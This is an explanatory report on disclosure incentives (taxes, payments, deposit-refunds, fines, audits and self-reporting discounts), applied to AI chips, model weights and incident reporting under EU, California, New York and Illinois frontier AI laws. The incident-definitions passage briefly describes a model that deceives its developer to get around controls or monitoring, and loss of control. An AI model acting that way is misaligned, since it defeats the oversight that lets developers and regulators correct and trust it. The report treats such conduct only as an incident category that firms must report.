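# How governments get firms to disclose what they cannot check: payments, taxes and penalties, applied to AI compute, model weights and incidents

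## What a regulator can and cannot check

Much regulation requires firms to tell the government what they own or what has happened on their premises, and the government acts on the answer. This works least well where nobody outside the firm can check the answer. Suppose a firm owns 10,000 AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and must declare them all. It declares 7,000 and keeps the other 3,000 in a rented building under a subsidiary's name. Inspectors visit the address on the form, count 7,000 chips and match the serial numbers. Every line of the declaration is true, but the inspectors miss the other chips because, as the firm knows, the regulator can count only what someone shows it.

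Governments faced the same problem long before AI, with money in foreign accounts, waste in rivers and unregistered guns. They have tried taxing what people hold, paying them to disclose it, taking a deposit and returning it when they provide proof, auditing them and fining violators, and reducing penalties for those who come forward. Whether any of these would get the 3,000 chips disclosed depends on exactly what the regulator cannot see, which people often don't specify when they call something "unverifiable".

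### One-sided proof

Suppose a second firm owns exactly 7,000 chips and declares all of them. It can show inspectors every rack, hand over its invoices and swear an oath, but none of this rules out more chips in a building it has not mentioned. The regulator cannot tell the two firms apart, because each has produced 7,000 chips and a statement that there are no more. This is one-sided proof, in which a firm can prove that it has something but not that it has nothing more.

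Inspections are much better at catching firms that overstate their chip counts than firms that understate them. A firm that claimed 12,000 chips would have to show the inspector 12,000, or borrow some for the day, which serial numbers make harder. To understate its count, a firm only has to keep some chips out of sight. This also hurts honest firms, because they cannot prove that they have no hidden chips.

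A regulator can check a firm's declaration more fully when someone else has recorded how many chips the firm bought. If the manufacturer's sales records list 10,000 chips for a firm that declares 7,000, the firm has 3,000 left to explain. If it produces all 10,000, it has shown that it is hiding none of the chips in those records. It could still be hiding chips that it bought second-hand or through a company that the records don't link to it. How far a firm can prove that it has no other chips therefore depends on how much of its total someone else has recorded.

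### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

Sometimes "cannot check" means that the regulator can neither find the thing nor test a statement about it. A manager's private estimate of how dangerous a model might become is an example, because no inspection can show that the manager reported it falsely. A larger fine does not help, because the regulator will never have the evidence to impose it.

More often, the regulator has some chance of discovering what a firm hides. It might inspect one site in ten, notice an electricity bill that looks too large, or hear from an employee. The 3,000 chips may stay hidden for years, but the firm cannot count on that, so the threat of a fine can give it a reason to disclose them.

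The word can also describe a gap in a report. A regulator can check what a report contains but cannot find what is missing from it. The inspectors, for example, could confirm that the 7,000 serial numbers matched, but not that the report was complete.

*Incomplete verification* here means that the regulator can confirm each chip, copy or event that a firm discloses, but finds each one the firm withholds with a probability below one, possibly as low as zero. The term excludes cases in which the regulator must take the firm's word even for a disclosed item. This exclusion matters for payments in particular, because a government that pays for each declared chip and cannot check that the chip exists is paying only for the declaration.

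### Compute, model weights and incidents

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. The number of chips a firm has, often converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, measures its capacity. The laws instead count the arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that the chips have done. The American state laws cover a model once its training has taken more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's safety rules apply from 10^25.

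If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, roughly the rate of an H100, the 3,000 hidden chips perform 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach a total of 10^25 operations in a little over three months and 10^26 in a little over two and a half years. All 10,000 chips together would reach 10^26 in under ten months.

Chips are easier for a regulator to see than anything else an AI firm might hide. They are physical, they use a lot of power, and at least their sale leaves a record outside the firm that uses them. But the buyer can then move a chip, resell it or rent out its time, which may leave no further record.

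The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone with a copy of the file containing a model's weights, and enough chips, can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Making a copy involves no sale or shipment, so the regulator has no independent total to compare with the number of copies a firm declares. If the firm deletes a copy in front of inspectors, that proves only that one copy is gone. Paying firms to disclose copies could also lead them to make more copies to disclose.

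An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm, came close to causing it, or acted outside its authorization. The statutes draw a smaller circle. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois act list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
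- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

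These incidents differ in how much an outsider would notice. Fifty deaths would leave many traces outside the firm, but a model that evades monitoring on its developer's own servers may leave only a log file, which the developer owns. In both states, the duty to report also depends on what the developer knows. The reporting period can start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. To prove that a firm failed to report an incident, the state would have to show that it happened and that the firm knew about it.

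A California State Assembly committee analysis of the state's law, SB 53, records that changes to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to events that result in harm. As a result, a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody so far is not in itself reportable under any of the three state laws. The EU's code of practice, which spells out how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the AI-testing organisation METR, lists the exfiltration of weights among the serious incidents that developers must report under the code.

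### The six quantities

The firm with 3,000 chips in a rented building has a choice to make, and six quantities describe it.

- *c*, the disclosure cost, is what the firm loses by disclosing one more chip or event. Rivals learn something, the firm's reputation may suffer, and later rules and lawsuits can reach whatever it has declared.
- *p*, the detection probability, is the chance that an undisclosed chip or event comes to light anyway.
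- *f*, the fine, is the penalty per undisclosed chip or event, which the firm pays only if someone finds it. With p at one in ten and f at $20,000, hiding the 3,000 chips carries an expected fine of $6 million.
- *t*, the tax on holdings, is a charge on each unit the firm holds. In practice it lands on the units that the firm reports or that inspectors catch, so the firm saves 3,000 times t by declaring 7,000.
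- *s*, the payment for disclosure, is money or another benefit for each unit or event that the holder discloses. By declaring 7,000 the firm forgoes 3,000 times s.
- *D*, the deposit-refund, is a sum that the buyer pays at a visible purchase and gets back on proving later where the item is or how the buyer used it. Chips have such a purchase. A developer's copies of its own weights do not.

Whether telling the truth about all 10,000 chips costs a firm less depends on these six values. A government sets f, t, s and D by law and can raise p by spending on inspectors. It has less control over c but can still influence it. For example, New York and Illinois both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which should remove some of the reputational loss from reporting.

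### The reporting laws at the end of 2026

Four laws impose the main reporting duties on developers of the largest models. Kodama and Chen describe the European rules and California's SB 53. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fines in California. SB 53 takes effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a briefing that the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote before the governor signed the bill. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

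| Law | Developers it covers | Who receives the reports | Maximum fine | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | At least 10^25 operations in training a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fines only above $500 million in annual revenue | California Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
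| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

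No federal statute in the United States overrides the three state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a news report of November 29, describes attempts to override them through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. The pending FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what these laws contain. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since called for a version that leaves stricter state laws in force. On December 2, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

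The laws' compute thresholds raise the same problem as hidden chips, because the state mostly relies on the developer to tell it whether a model has passed 10^26 operations. The New York and Illinois acts include later fine-tuning in that count. Revenue is easier to establish because accounts and tax returns already exist. A developer over the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue must report its incidents, yet none of the three state laws fines it for failing to do so.

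New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. By statute, the statement must include the firm's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. The statutory list does not include chips or copies of weights, although the agency in each state may ask for more.

Illinois went furthest on outside checks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and give it unredacted documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that drafts of the California and New York laws had similar requirements that were later removed. The Illinois audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks and published reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a separate section. Regulators can also learn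 of problems from employees. California and Illinois protect risk staff who report dangers or violations to the authorities, but CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

The fines are small for firms of this size. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and California's bill had also started at $10 million. For a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Under the EU's formula, a firm with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million.

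A firm that gives false information in the New York or Illinois disclosure statement also owes $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it. If either state added a chip count to that filing and treated the omission as a single first violation, the firm with 3,000 hidden chips would, if caught, owe at most about $333 a chip, plus 33 cents a chip for each day it failed to correct the count.

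## Formal models: taxes, payments and deposits compared

A fine of $333 a chip may be ample or far too small, depending on how likely inspectors are to find hidden chips and what the firm loses by declaring them. The algebra below combines the six quantities for a single unit, which could be a chip, a copy of a model or an incident. It compares what a firm pays if it discloses the unit with what it should expect to pay if it doesn't. The algebra is not taken from a published paper.

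### Disclosing a unit or hiding it

Take a tax on holdings first. A firm that discloses a unit pays the tax and bears the disclosure cost, so disclosing costs it

t + c.

If the firm hides the unit, it pays nothing unless someone finds it, which happens with probability p. In that case the firm owes the tax after all, pays the fine, and suffers the disclosure cost too, because the unit is now out in the open. On average, hiding costs

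p(t + f + c).

The firm discloses if t + c ≤ p(t + f + c). Collecting the t + c terms on one side turns this into (1 − p)(t + c) ≤ pf, which is easier to read: hiding saves the firm t + c whenever the unit stays hidden, and costs it f whenever the unit doesn't. Dividing by 1 − p gives the condition for an honest report under a tax:

t + c ≤ pf/(1 − p).

Now replace the tax with a payment. A firm that discloses receives s and still bears c. A firm that hides expects to lose p(f + c), since a unit that inspectors have to find for themselves earns no payment. The firm discloses if c − s ≤ p(f + c), or

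s ≥ (1 − p)c − pf.

A reduced penalty for past concealment counts towards the payment s, just as cash does, provided the firm believes the state will keep its promise.

This assumes that the regulator can confirm a unit once the firm discloses it. It also assumes that the firm cares only about average cost, whereas a risk-averse firm would disclose somewhat sooner. A third assumption is that discovery damages the firm's secrets and reputation as much as disclosure does. If discovery does more damage, as it would if the concealment itself caused a scandal, the extra damage acts like a larger fine. The last assumption, that p is the same whatever else the firm reports, is doubtful, because a firm that declares 7,000 chips has told inspectors where to start looking, while a firm that declares none may never be inspected.

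### Where a tax has to become a payment

With no tax and no payment, both conditions reduce to (1 − p)c ≤ pf, which holds when

p ≥ c/(c + f).

Below this detection probability, a firm won't report a unit even if reporting is untaxed, because it would still bear the disclosure cost. Any tax gives it more reason not to report, and only a payment will get it to do so. Above this probability, the firm would report without being paid, and the government can collect some tax without causing the firm to hide the unit.

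Suppose c is $20 and f is $100. The switch then comes at 20/120, or one in six. Only the proportions matter, so $20,000 and $100,000 would give the same result.

| Detection probability | Smallest payment that gets a report | Largest tax that firms report honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | none |
| 5% | $14 | none |
| 10% | $8 | none |
| 16.7% (one in six) | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | not needed | $13.33 |
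| 50% | not needed | $80 |

With a 5% chance of being caught, a firm that hides the unit has a 95% chance of saving the $20 disclosure cost, which is worth $19, and faces an expected fine of $5. The payment therefore has to be at least $14. With a 25% chance, pf/(1 − p) is $33.33, and subtracting the $20 disclosure cost gives a maximum tax of $13.33.

The best tax changes sign in a similar way in research on household rubbish. Fullerton and Kinnaman's *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping* starts with households that can only recycle their garbage or put it out for collection. The best collection fee then covers the cost of collection plus the environmental harm. Once households can also burn or dump their waste where nobody can tax them, a fee pushes them towards doing so. The best tax on collected garbage then becomes negative, meaning the town does better to reward people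 for putting it out.

Auerbach (2018), in *Property Rights Enforcement with Unverifiable Incomes*, models a planner who taxes producers to pay for law enforcement, when those producers can conceal income at a cost. The higher that cost, the more the planner can tax. In the comparison here, the cost of hiding is the expected fine, but any other expense of hiding, such as renting a building under a subsidiary's name, also raises the maximum tax.

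A government that doesn't want to pay $14 a unit at a 5% detection probability could instead raise the fine to $380, raise the detection probability to one in six, or cut the disclosure cost to $5.26. An extra dollar of fine lowers the necessary payment by only 5 cents, because the firm expects to pay the fine one time in twenty, while a dollar off the disclosure cost lowers it by 95 cents. Where detection is rare, keeping reports confidential is therefore a valuable way to lower that cost, probably more valuable than most legislators would guess. Fines, however, can be multiplied by ten at almost no expense if the legislature is willing.

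If the firm with 3,000 hidden chips faced a one-in-ten chance of discovery and a fine of $20,000 a chip, it would report them as long as declaring each chip cost it less than about $2,220. With a fine of $333 a chip, and leaving aside the daily penalty for late correction, it would report them only if declaring each one cost less than $37.

### Firms with more and less to lose

So far we have assumed that the regulator knows c. In reality only the firm knows it, and it surely differs from firm to firm. Suppose 100 firms are each hiding one unit, with disclosure costs spread evenly between $0 and $100. The fine is still $100 and the detection probability is still 5%.

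Without a payment, a firm discloses if c is below $5.26, so about 5.3 of the 100 firms disclose. A payment of $14 gets all 20 firms with c up to $20 to disclose, at a total cost of $280. Since 5.3 of them would have disclosed anyway, the government pays about $19 for each of the 14.7 extra disclosures.

| Payment per unit | Firms that disclose, out of 100 | Total paid | Cost per added disclosure |
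|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.3 | $0 | n/a |
| $14 | 20 | $280 | $19 |
| $42.50 | 50 | $2,125 | $47.50 |
| $90 | 100 | $9,000 | $95 |

The price rises because the government has to offer every firm the same amount. To bring in a twenty-first firm, it must raise the payment to $14.95 for all 21, which adds about $34 to the total cost. It can't limit the higher payment to firms with more to lose, because every firm would then claim to be one of them.

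A tax has the opposite effect on the same firms. At a detection probability of 25%, about 33 in 100 would disclose if there were no tax. With a tax of $13.33, only the 20 whose disclosure cost is $20 or less still disclose, and the other 13 hide.

The more serious problem is that the firms with the highest disclosure costs stay out. With a payment of $14, the 20 firms that disclose have an average disclosure cost of $10, and the 80 that don't have an average of $60. A firm's cost may be high because it bought its chips in breach of export rules, or trained a model that would bring it under a law it has so far avoided. Small payments therefore tend to fill the register with firms that had little to hide, and a regulator who took them as typical would badly underestimate how much the others have to hide. The register may still be useful, since inspectors no longer need to look for the units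 on it. If they can spend the time they save on the firms that didn't disclose, p rises for those firms.

### The upper limit on payments

A larger payment would seem to be the answer for firms with more to lose, but there is a ceiling on it. Let a stand for the net cost of acquiring one more unit that qualifies for the payment. A unit that a firm acquires in order to disclose it holds no secrets, so disclosing it costs next to nothing. If s is greater than a, the firm makes a profit of s − a on each one and will go on acquiring them. A payment therefore has to satisfy

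(1 − p)c − pf ≤ s ≤ a.

Sometimes no payment is high enough to get firms to disclose their units but low enough not to encourage them to get more. If the disclosure cost c is $20, the fine f is $100 and the detection probability p is 5%, the payment must be at least $14. If firms can get another unit for $10, a $14 payment will produce units that would not otherwise have existed. To lower the necessary payment to $10, the government would have to raise the detection probability to about 8.3%. Among the 100 firms with different disclosure costs, an acquisition cost of $30 caps the payment at $30, and at most 37 of them would disclose their hidden units. Governments that paid for guns and for the destruction of industrial gases have run into this limit.

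The relevant cost, *a*, is often well below the retail price. If a firm can buy a chip, disclose it and resell it, *a* is only the loss on the resale. If it can borrow the chip for the day of the inspection, *a* is the rent. Recording serial numbers stops a firm from claiming twice for the same chip, and taking the chip away raises *a* to the chip's full price, though a broken or obsolete chip may still be cheap. For a copy of a model's weights, *a* is close to zero, so no payment per copy is safe. Similarly, a firm paid for each incident it reports can report trivial ones.

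A firm may be able to forge evidence of a chip for less than the price of a real one, and the cost of forgery then sets the ceiling on the payment per chip. Most theory about rules that rely on evidence assumes that people who have the evidence can show it for free and that nobody can fake it. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) instead lets people falsify evidence at a cost, as parents do when they give a false address to get a child into a better school.

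A government could try to pay only for units that existed before it announced the scheme. This works if an older record proves that a unit existed by then, but a regulator with such a record already had information that could help it find the unit.

### Deposits

A deposit avoids most of this by taking the money from the buyer first. Shops have long charged a small deposit on bottles and refunded it when the customer returns the empty. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, lists other products covered by such systems, including lead-acid batteries, motor oil, tyres, electronics and various hazardous materials.

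Economists usually propose taxing each unit of pollution according to the harm it does. *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2000) points out that such a tax on hazardous waste gives firms a reason to dump it secretly and avoid the tax. The paper shows that the government can get the same result without measuring the dumping, by taxing the product at purchase and paying a refund for clean disposal. The purchase is easy to observe, and the refund gives the owner a reason to prove clean disposal, so only those who dump the waste end up out of pocket.

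Suppose buyers pay a $14 deposit on each of 100 units and later prove that they disposed of 80 properly. The government collects $1,400, pays back $1,120 and keeps $280. A $14 tax on each of the 20 dumped units would have raised the same $280, if the government could have found them. This holds generally in Fullerton and Wolverton's model, where revenue from the tax on purchases, minus the refunds, equals what the tax on pollution would have raised.

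They also explain why the scheme needs both a tax on purchases and a refund for clean behaviour. A tax on pollution makes firms produce more cleanly and makes the product more expensive, so people buy less of it. A refund alone also makes production cleaner, but it makes the product cheaper, so people buy more. The tax on purchases cancels that effect. Paying firms to disclose, without a tax alongside, attracts new units for the same reason.

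Applied to disclosure, the algebra barely changes. By the time a firm decides whether to report a unit, it has already paid D. If it discloses, it gets D back and bears c. If it hides the unit, it loses D for good and still expects to lose p(f + c). So it discloses if

D ≥ (1 − p)c − pf,

which is the condition for the payment with D in place of s. A deposit of $14 does the work of a payment of $14. What differs is who pays, as the figures for a firm with c at $20, f at $100 and p at 5% make clear.

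| Scheme | Cost to the firm if it discloses | Expected cost to the firm if it hides | Cost to the government per disclosed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $20 | $6 | $0 |
| Payment of $14 | $6 | $6 | $14 |
| Deposit of $14 | $20 | $20 | $0 |

Both schemes close the $14 gap between disclosing and hiding, the payment by making disclosure cheaper and the deposit by making concealment more expensive. Among 100 firms with different disclosure costs, the same 20 disclose under either scheme. The government spends $280 under the payment. Under the deposit it collects $1,400, refunds $280 and keeps $1,120 from the firms that stay silent. Avoiding the payment saves the public more than $280, because taxes discourage work and other activity, so a dollar of public revenue costs people more than a dollar to provide (Fullerton and Wolverton 2003, *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*).

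The buyers bear the cost instead. A firm that discloses is $14 worse off than it would be under the payment, and it loses the use of the money until the refund arrives. Sellers may bear some of the cost too. *On the Economics of Bottle Deposits* (2004), a CESifo working paper, finds that shops can pass on only part of the cost of taking bottles back. It also finds that in a competitive market the proceeds from deposits tend to lower the price of the drinks, which undoes part of the intended effect. This price effect is a reason for the government, not the seller, to keep unclaimed deposits on hidden holdings. Otherwise competing sellers would return some of the money through lower prices to all buyers, including those who hide what they bought.

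The ceiling on payments also doesn't apply to the deposit, because a firm that buys a unit just to claim the refund has already paid the same amount as a deposit. The government could in principle set D at $90 and get a report from all 100 firms. This works only if every refunded unit carried a deposit. If firms could claim refunds on units they bought before the scheme began, or in another country, those refunds would be subject to the same ceiling as any other payment. Fullerton and Wolverton warn that a high enough refund could lead people to steal waste from others, or even to create it. A government would also have to collect deposits on imports and decide what to do about exports.

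The most important condition is that someone can observe the purchase. Fullerton and Wolverton's examples of failure are subsistence farmers, who eat what they grow instead of selling it, and small firms in informal markets, such as Mexican brick-makers who fire their kilns with old tyres. A tax on bricks with a subsidy for cleaner propane ought to work, but nobody can reliably tax the bricks. Chips bought from the manufacturer meet the condition, but smuggled chips and copied weights do not. A large deposit also gives buyers a reason to avoid the official seller. At $90 a unit, the ceiling that matters for the deposit is the extra cost of buying through a channel that keeps no records.

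A bottle deposit ends when the customer returns the bottle, but a chip stays in use for years after its owner has shown an inspector where it is. If the government refunds the whole deposit at the first inspection, it has no money left to withhold if the chip later disappears. Mining bonds are a better model. Fullerton and Wolverton describe bonds that a mining company pays at the start and recovers in proportion to how well it cleans up the site when the mine closes. Under a similar scheme for chips, the government would refund the deposit in instalments or at the end of the chip's life.

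*The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) argues that the tax and the refund can apply to different goods, at different rates and on different sides of the market, so the refund can go to someone other than the buyer. For several pollutants, their 2003 paper sets the deposit equal to the harm from the worst one and refunds part of it for the milder ones. A regulator could treat uses of a chip the same way, refunding the full deposit to an owner who proves a harmless use and part of it to one who proves only that the chip still exists.

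### Rules for people who can withhold but cannot overstate

Another branch of theory concerns whether a regulator needs money at all, or could simply treat silence as a bad sign. If firms could prove any true statement about themselves, a firm with no hidden chips would prove that at once to escape suspicion. The regulator would then suspect the remaining firms of hiding more, so the one with the least to hide would prove its figure too, and so on until only the worst firm was silent. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, traces this argument to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981 and reports that later papers agree it fails when proof is one-sided.

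Jiang's example is a hedge fund that shows investors its early trading record. The investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can leave out a bad start, and even a long record might omit earlier trades. The problem is worse with chips, because every firm wants the regulator to believe it has few, and any firm with more chips can report the same low number.

Hurwicz, Maskin and Postlewaite (1995), in *Feasible Nash Implementation of Social Choice*, treat this as a general problem in mechanism design. A planner wants to redistribute goods among several people according to some rule, but doesn't know what each of them owns. People can hide part of their property and consume it privately, but they can't claim more than they have, because the planner can require them to "place the claimed endowments on the table".

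Their first result is that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. The planner's instructions must be physically possible even when people lie, and the planner can't hand out goods that don't exist. What a person can claim must therefore depend on what that person has, so a system of pure declarations, in which owners of different amounts can all fill in the same form, won't work.

The second result is that, if people can withhold goods, a rule works if and only if it leaves nobody worse off than keeping what they started with. Trockel's *Social Design* (2019) reprints the proof in a shortened form. The "only if" direction is easy to see. Anyone can show almost nothing and keep the rest, and the planner can take only what is shown, so a person whom the rule would leave worse off would withhold their goods. Similarly, in the simple comparison, when p is zero, no tax gets an honest report,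 and the payment has to cover the whole of c.

The other direction is more surprising because it means the planner can get a full and true account without inspectors. This requires at least three people who know what the others own. Each one reports everybody's holdings, not just their own. Suppose three firms have 10 chips each.

- If all the reports agree, the planner applies the rule.
- If firm A puts only 7 chips on the table while B and C report that it has 10, A loses the 7 and is left with the 3 it hid. It would have done better by telling the truth, since the rule leaves it at least as well off as with its original 10.
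- If all three agree to report that A has 7, A can break the agreement by putting 10 on the table. A firm that shows more than anyone said it had receives everything on the table, which here is all 30 chips. So the shared lie gives A a reason to expose it.

The paper offers this scheme as a proof that such rules exist, but it would make a bad law. Suppose all three firms are honest, but B miscounts and reports that A has 9 chips. Under the paper's formula, C receives all 30 chips, and A loses everything even though it showed every chip it had. No legislature would confiscate a company's data centre because its rivals' estimates disagree. The scheme also guards only against one firm changing its report alone, not against several changing theirs together.

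Hurwicz and colleagues also consider a variation, closer to something a regulator could use, in which people can destroy their goods but can't secretly enjoy them. The rule then no longer has to leave everyone as well off as before, as long as it leaves each person with something. The planner can take a real share, because hiding goods no longer preserves their value to the owner. A hidden chip is worth having only if the firm can power it, cool it and run work on it without attracting notice. Anything that makes hidden chips less useful therefore creates room for a tax, even if inspectors find no more of them.

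These schemes are weakest in what they assume the holders know about each other. Dagan, Serrano and Volij (1999), in *Feasible Implementation of Taxation Methods*, study a planner that wants to tax incomes it can't see. If the taxpayers know one another's incomes and report them all to a central agency, the planner can carry out any method of taxation, even when groups of taxpayers collude. The scheme still works with some gaps in what they know, but if each taxpayer knows only their own income, no method works. AI developers are unlikely to know their rivals' chip counts well enough for the first scheme. The companies that sell and house the chips know much more, so a regulator that wanted to rely on others' knowledge would have to start with them.

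## Formal models: audits, reduced penalties and holders who gain from doubt

Deposits work only if someone can observe the purchase, and cross-reporting works only if firms know one another's holdings. When neither condition holds, a regulator usually relies on inspections and fines. It must decide how many firms to inspect, which ones, and how to treat a violator who comes forward before an inspector arrives.

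### Charging less for a report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, argue that a violator who reports should pay about as much as they would expect to pay by keeping quiet. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 fine expects to lose $10,000, so a guaranteed penalty of slightly less than $10,000 is enough to get them to report. Breaking the rule costs almost the same as before, so almost the same people break it, but the state no longer has to look for those who report.

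Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have broken a rule. The state inspects one firm in ten, at $5,000 per inspection, and always recognises a violation when it inspects.

| | No discount | Penalty of $9,900 for those who report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of breaking the rule | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Inspections | 100 | 80 |
| Cost of inspections | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Violations the state learns about | 20 | 200 |
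| Penalties collected | $2,000,000 | $1,980,000 |

The state saves a fifth of its inspection budget because a fifth of the firms have reported and need no inspection. A regulator that wants to know what firms are doing gains more from learning of all 200 violations instead of 20.

Kaplow and Shavell add that people who dislike risk are better off with a certain penalty than with a small chance of a large one. They also show that some enforcement is always worth its cost under such a scheme, even where inspections are so expensive that the state would do best to have none without it. When the expected fine is close to zero, nearly everyone breaks the rule and reports it, so few people are left to inspect and the first bit of enforcement costs almost nothing.

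All 80 of the scheme's remaining inspections fall on innocent firms, and an official who knows this will be tempted to cancel them. But if firms expect the inspections to stop, they can hide without risking a penalty, and they will stop reporting. Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Voluntary Disclosure Schemes for Offshore Tax Evasion*, point out that results of this type depend on an authority that can commit itself to auditing people it knows to be honest.

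The simple version also leaves out the disclosure cost c. Including it changes the condition for an honest report to r ≤ pf − (1 − p)c, where r is the penalty for those who report. If reporting costs a firm $5,000 in secrecy and reputation, r has to fall to $5,500. Even with that reduction, the violator loses $10,500 in total by reporting, the same amount it would expect to lose by hiding. Once c passes about $11,100, forgiving the whole penalty isn't enough, and the state would have to pay the firm to report.

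One objection is that the discount doesn't deter violators whom the fine fails to deter, because it only preserves the deterrence the fine already provides. A firm that stands to make $50 million from a violation will commit it whether the expected penalty is $10,000 or $9,900. Even the best scheme in Kaplow and Shavell's basic model sets the penalty for a reported act below the harm the act does, because inspections cost money. The state gains only information from such a firm, and only if the firm's disclosure cost is low. With a maximum fine of $1 million, as in California, and a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a developer offered a complete waiver would report an incident only if reporting it cost less than about $111,000.

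Another objection is that the discount rewards violators. A reduced penalty of $9,900 barely does so, but one of $5,000 does, because firms that would gain between $5,000 and $10,000 from a violation, and were previously deterred, can now commit it, report it and keep the difference. The same thing happens when the state sets a single low penalty to suit firms with high disclosure costs. A penalty of $5,500 leaves deterrence unchanged for a firm that loses $5,000 by reporting, but nearly halves it for a firm that loses nothing. Because the regulator can't observe each firm's disclosure cost, c, a discount that gets most violators to report will probably weaken deterrence for some of them.

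Kaplow and Shavell say that their analysis also covers accidents, such as leaks that happen despite a firm's precautions and that the firm then reports. The analysis should carry over to AI incidents as long as the developer knows that an incident has happened. A developer that doesn't monitor its models has nothing to report, and even a small penalty on reported incidents gives it a reason not to monitor them.

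### Which firms to inspect

Giving every report the same chance of inspection ignores what the reports contain. Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, study a collector who wants money from people whose wealth he can't see but can verify with a costly audit. In their efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited. The audits are still random, and some people who are audited and found honest get money back. Border and Sobel don't allow the collector to pay anyone more than that person has paid in, so these refunds are never a net reward.

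An example with invented figures shows why it helps to charge honest people and then return the money. Small owners have $75 each and large owners have $200. The collector audits one in five of those who claim to be small, takes everything from any liar it catches, and wants to collect an average of $60 from each small owner.

- If he simply charges $60, a large owner who claims to be small expects to lose 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $200, or $88. The collector therefore can't charge large owners more than $88 without driving them to lie.
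- If he charges $75 and returns it all after an audit that confirms the claim, honest small owners still pay $60 on average. The liar never gets the rebate and expects to lose 0.8 × $75 + 0.2 × $200, or $100.

The rebate lets the collector raise the charge on large owners by $12 with no extra audits. But this depends on the audit being conclusive. If an audit can miss hidden wealth, a careful liar may get the rebate too. If audits find hidden wealth only half the time, the charge falls to $74 without the rebate and $80 with it, so the rebate adds $6 instead of $12.

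This problem does less damage to the advice on whom to audit. Border and Sobel's result suggests spending more of a chip regulator's inspection budget on firms that declare suspiciously few chips. A regulator naturally tends to inspect the large data centres on its register, since it knows where they are, but a firm can then lower its chance of an inspection by declaring fewer chips.

### Offering a discount after a leak

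Tax authorities often offer reduced fines just after they have obtained a list of account holders. In 2007 the British authority took legal action to make five large banks hand over details of customers' offshore accounts, then offered those customers a 10% fine rate if they disclosed everything. Gould and Rablen model such schemes. In their model, an amnesty attracts nobody if the authority has no new information, because a taxpayer who found hiding worthwhile last year has no reason to start disclosing. A leak raises the chance of being caught when the taxpayer has already decided to hide.

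Some people on the list are honest and some are evaders, and the authority can't tell which are which. Each can admit to evasion and pay the tax plus a fine, or claim to be honest and send supporting documents. Honest people already have the documents, while evaders have to forge them. The authority can commit in advance to the rate of the fine, but it will audit a claim of honesty only if the audit is likely to recover its cost.

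The choice of fine then depends largely on the cost of forgery. Suppose each evader owes $100,000 in tax, the full fine adds another $100,000, a convincing forgery costs $130,000 and an audit costs $20,000. If the authority sets the fine at 30% of the tax, a true disclosure costs $130,000, the same as a forgery. This is just low enough for all the evaders to disclose, so nobody needs an audit. If the authority keeps the full fine, some evaders will lie. Audits pay for themselves once one in ten people who claim to be honest is lying, so lying settles at that level.

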